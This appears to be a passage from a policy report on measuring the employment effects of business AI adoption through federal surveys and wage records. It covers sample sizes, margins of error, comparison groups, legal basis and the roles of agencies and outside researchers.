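In a constructed example, employment grows 1% at new users and 3% at matched non-users in the year after adoption. The gap is 1.01 / 1.03 − 1 ≈ −1.9%. The bureau would run the same calculation for the year before adoption. If the new users had already fallen behind by 0.8% that year, only about 1.1 points of the later gap would be new. The bureau should publish both gaps, and it shouldn't match firms on their earlier growth, because that would remove the earlier gap this test is meant to detect.

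The sample is probably large enough for a national figure. About 20,000 firms reply in each two-week round, and there are six panels, so the survey reaches roughly 120,000 responding firms. The share using AI rose by nearly eight percentage points in the year to late 2026, which suggests about 9,000 new users. About 80,000 firms would be left for comparison after excluding existing users and those that don't know. If employment growth varies between firms with a standard deviation of 40%, the margin of error would be:

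1.96 × 0.40 × √(1/9,000 + 1/80,000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

This counts every firm equally. For an industry with a tenth of the firms, the margin would be about 2.8 points, so the bureau would have to combine several years of data to detect small effects. Figures for workers aged 22 to 25 would be even less precise, because many small firms employ nobody in that age group.

Some firms in the comparison group will start using AI themselves, and following each set of firms for only three years also limits the error this causes. If AI cuts employment by 4% and a quarter of the comparison firms adopt it with the same result, the measured gap shrinks to about 3%. The bureau could survey a sample of the comparison firms again each year and publish the share that had adopted AI.

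The series would have to be called a gap rather than an effect, because managers who adopt AI may also be better at expanding a business, and the test on earlier years can't rule out every such difference. The gap also wouldn't add up to a national total. If a firm with AI gained ten jobs by taking customers from a competitor that lost ten, the series would show a positive gap even though total employment hadn't changed.

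If the bureau added the question in January 2027 and selected its first firms over that year, figures for the first quarter of 2028 could appear around the end of 2028. The delay for hiring figures could later be shortened somewhat by using a national directory of new hires. Employers must report new hires to their state within 20 days, and states pass the reports to the directory at least twice a month. Goldschlag recommends combining the directory with the quarterly records, which would require permission to use it and time to test the match.

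The legal basis is mostly in place. The Census Bureau already runs the survey and receives the wage records, and federal law protects the confidentiality of both. The bureau may need to amend some state agreements to allow the new use. The AI DATA Act would require it to collect data on changes in hiring and departures associated with AI, so a later administration couldn't simply stop the collection.

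### Dividing the work

Statistical agencies should do the work that needs legal powers or confidential records. This includes linking AI use to employment, matching customer lists and keeping definitions fixed for years. The Foundation for American Innovation calls consistency over time arguably the strongest reason to invest in federal surveys now. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked at the July hearing for standard definitions so that different measurements of AI's impact would be comparable.

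Independent groups are better placed to track chips, data centres and training compute, where public evidence is often enough and the technology changes faster than official surveys can adapt. They can also publish early estimates of effects. A monthly payroll dashboard can show a change in hiring many months before official wage records do, and researchers can later use those records to check how often the early estimates were right.

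Outside researchers should also be able to test the official series. Approved researchers already use confidential government records in secure research centres, and Goldschlag recommends more funding for AI studies there. They could try different comparison groups and publish how much the gap changes. If the gap disappeared when they compared firms with similar management or similar earlier investment in software, the Census Bureau would know to add a question about that factor.
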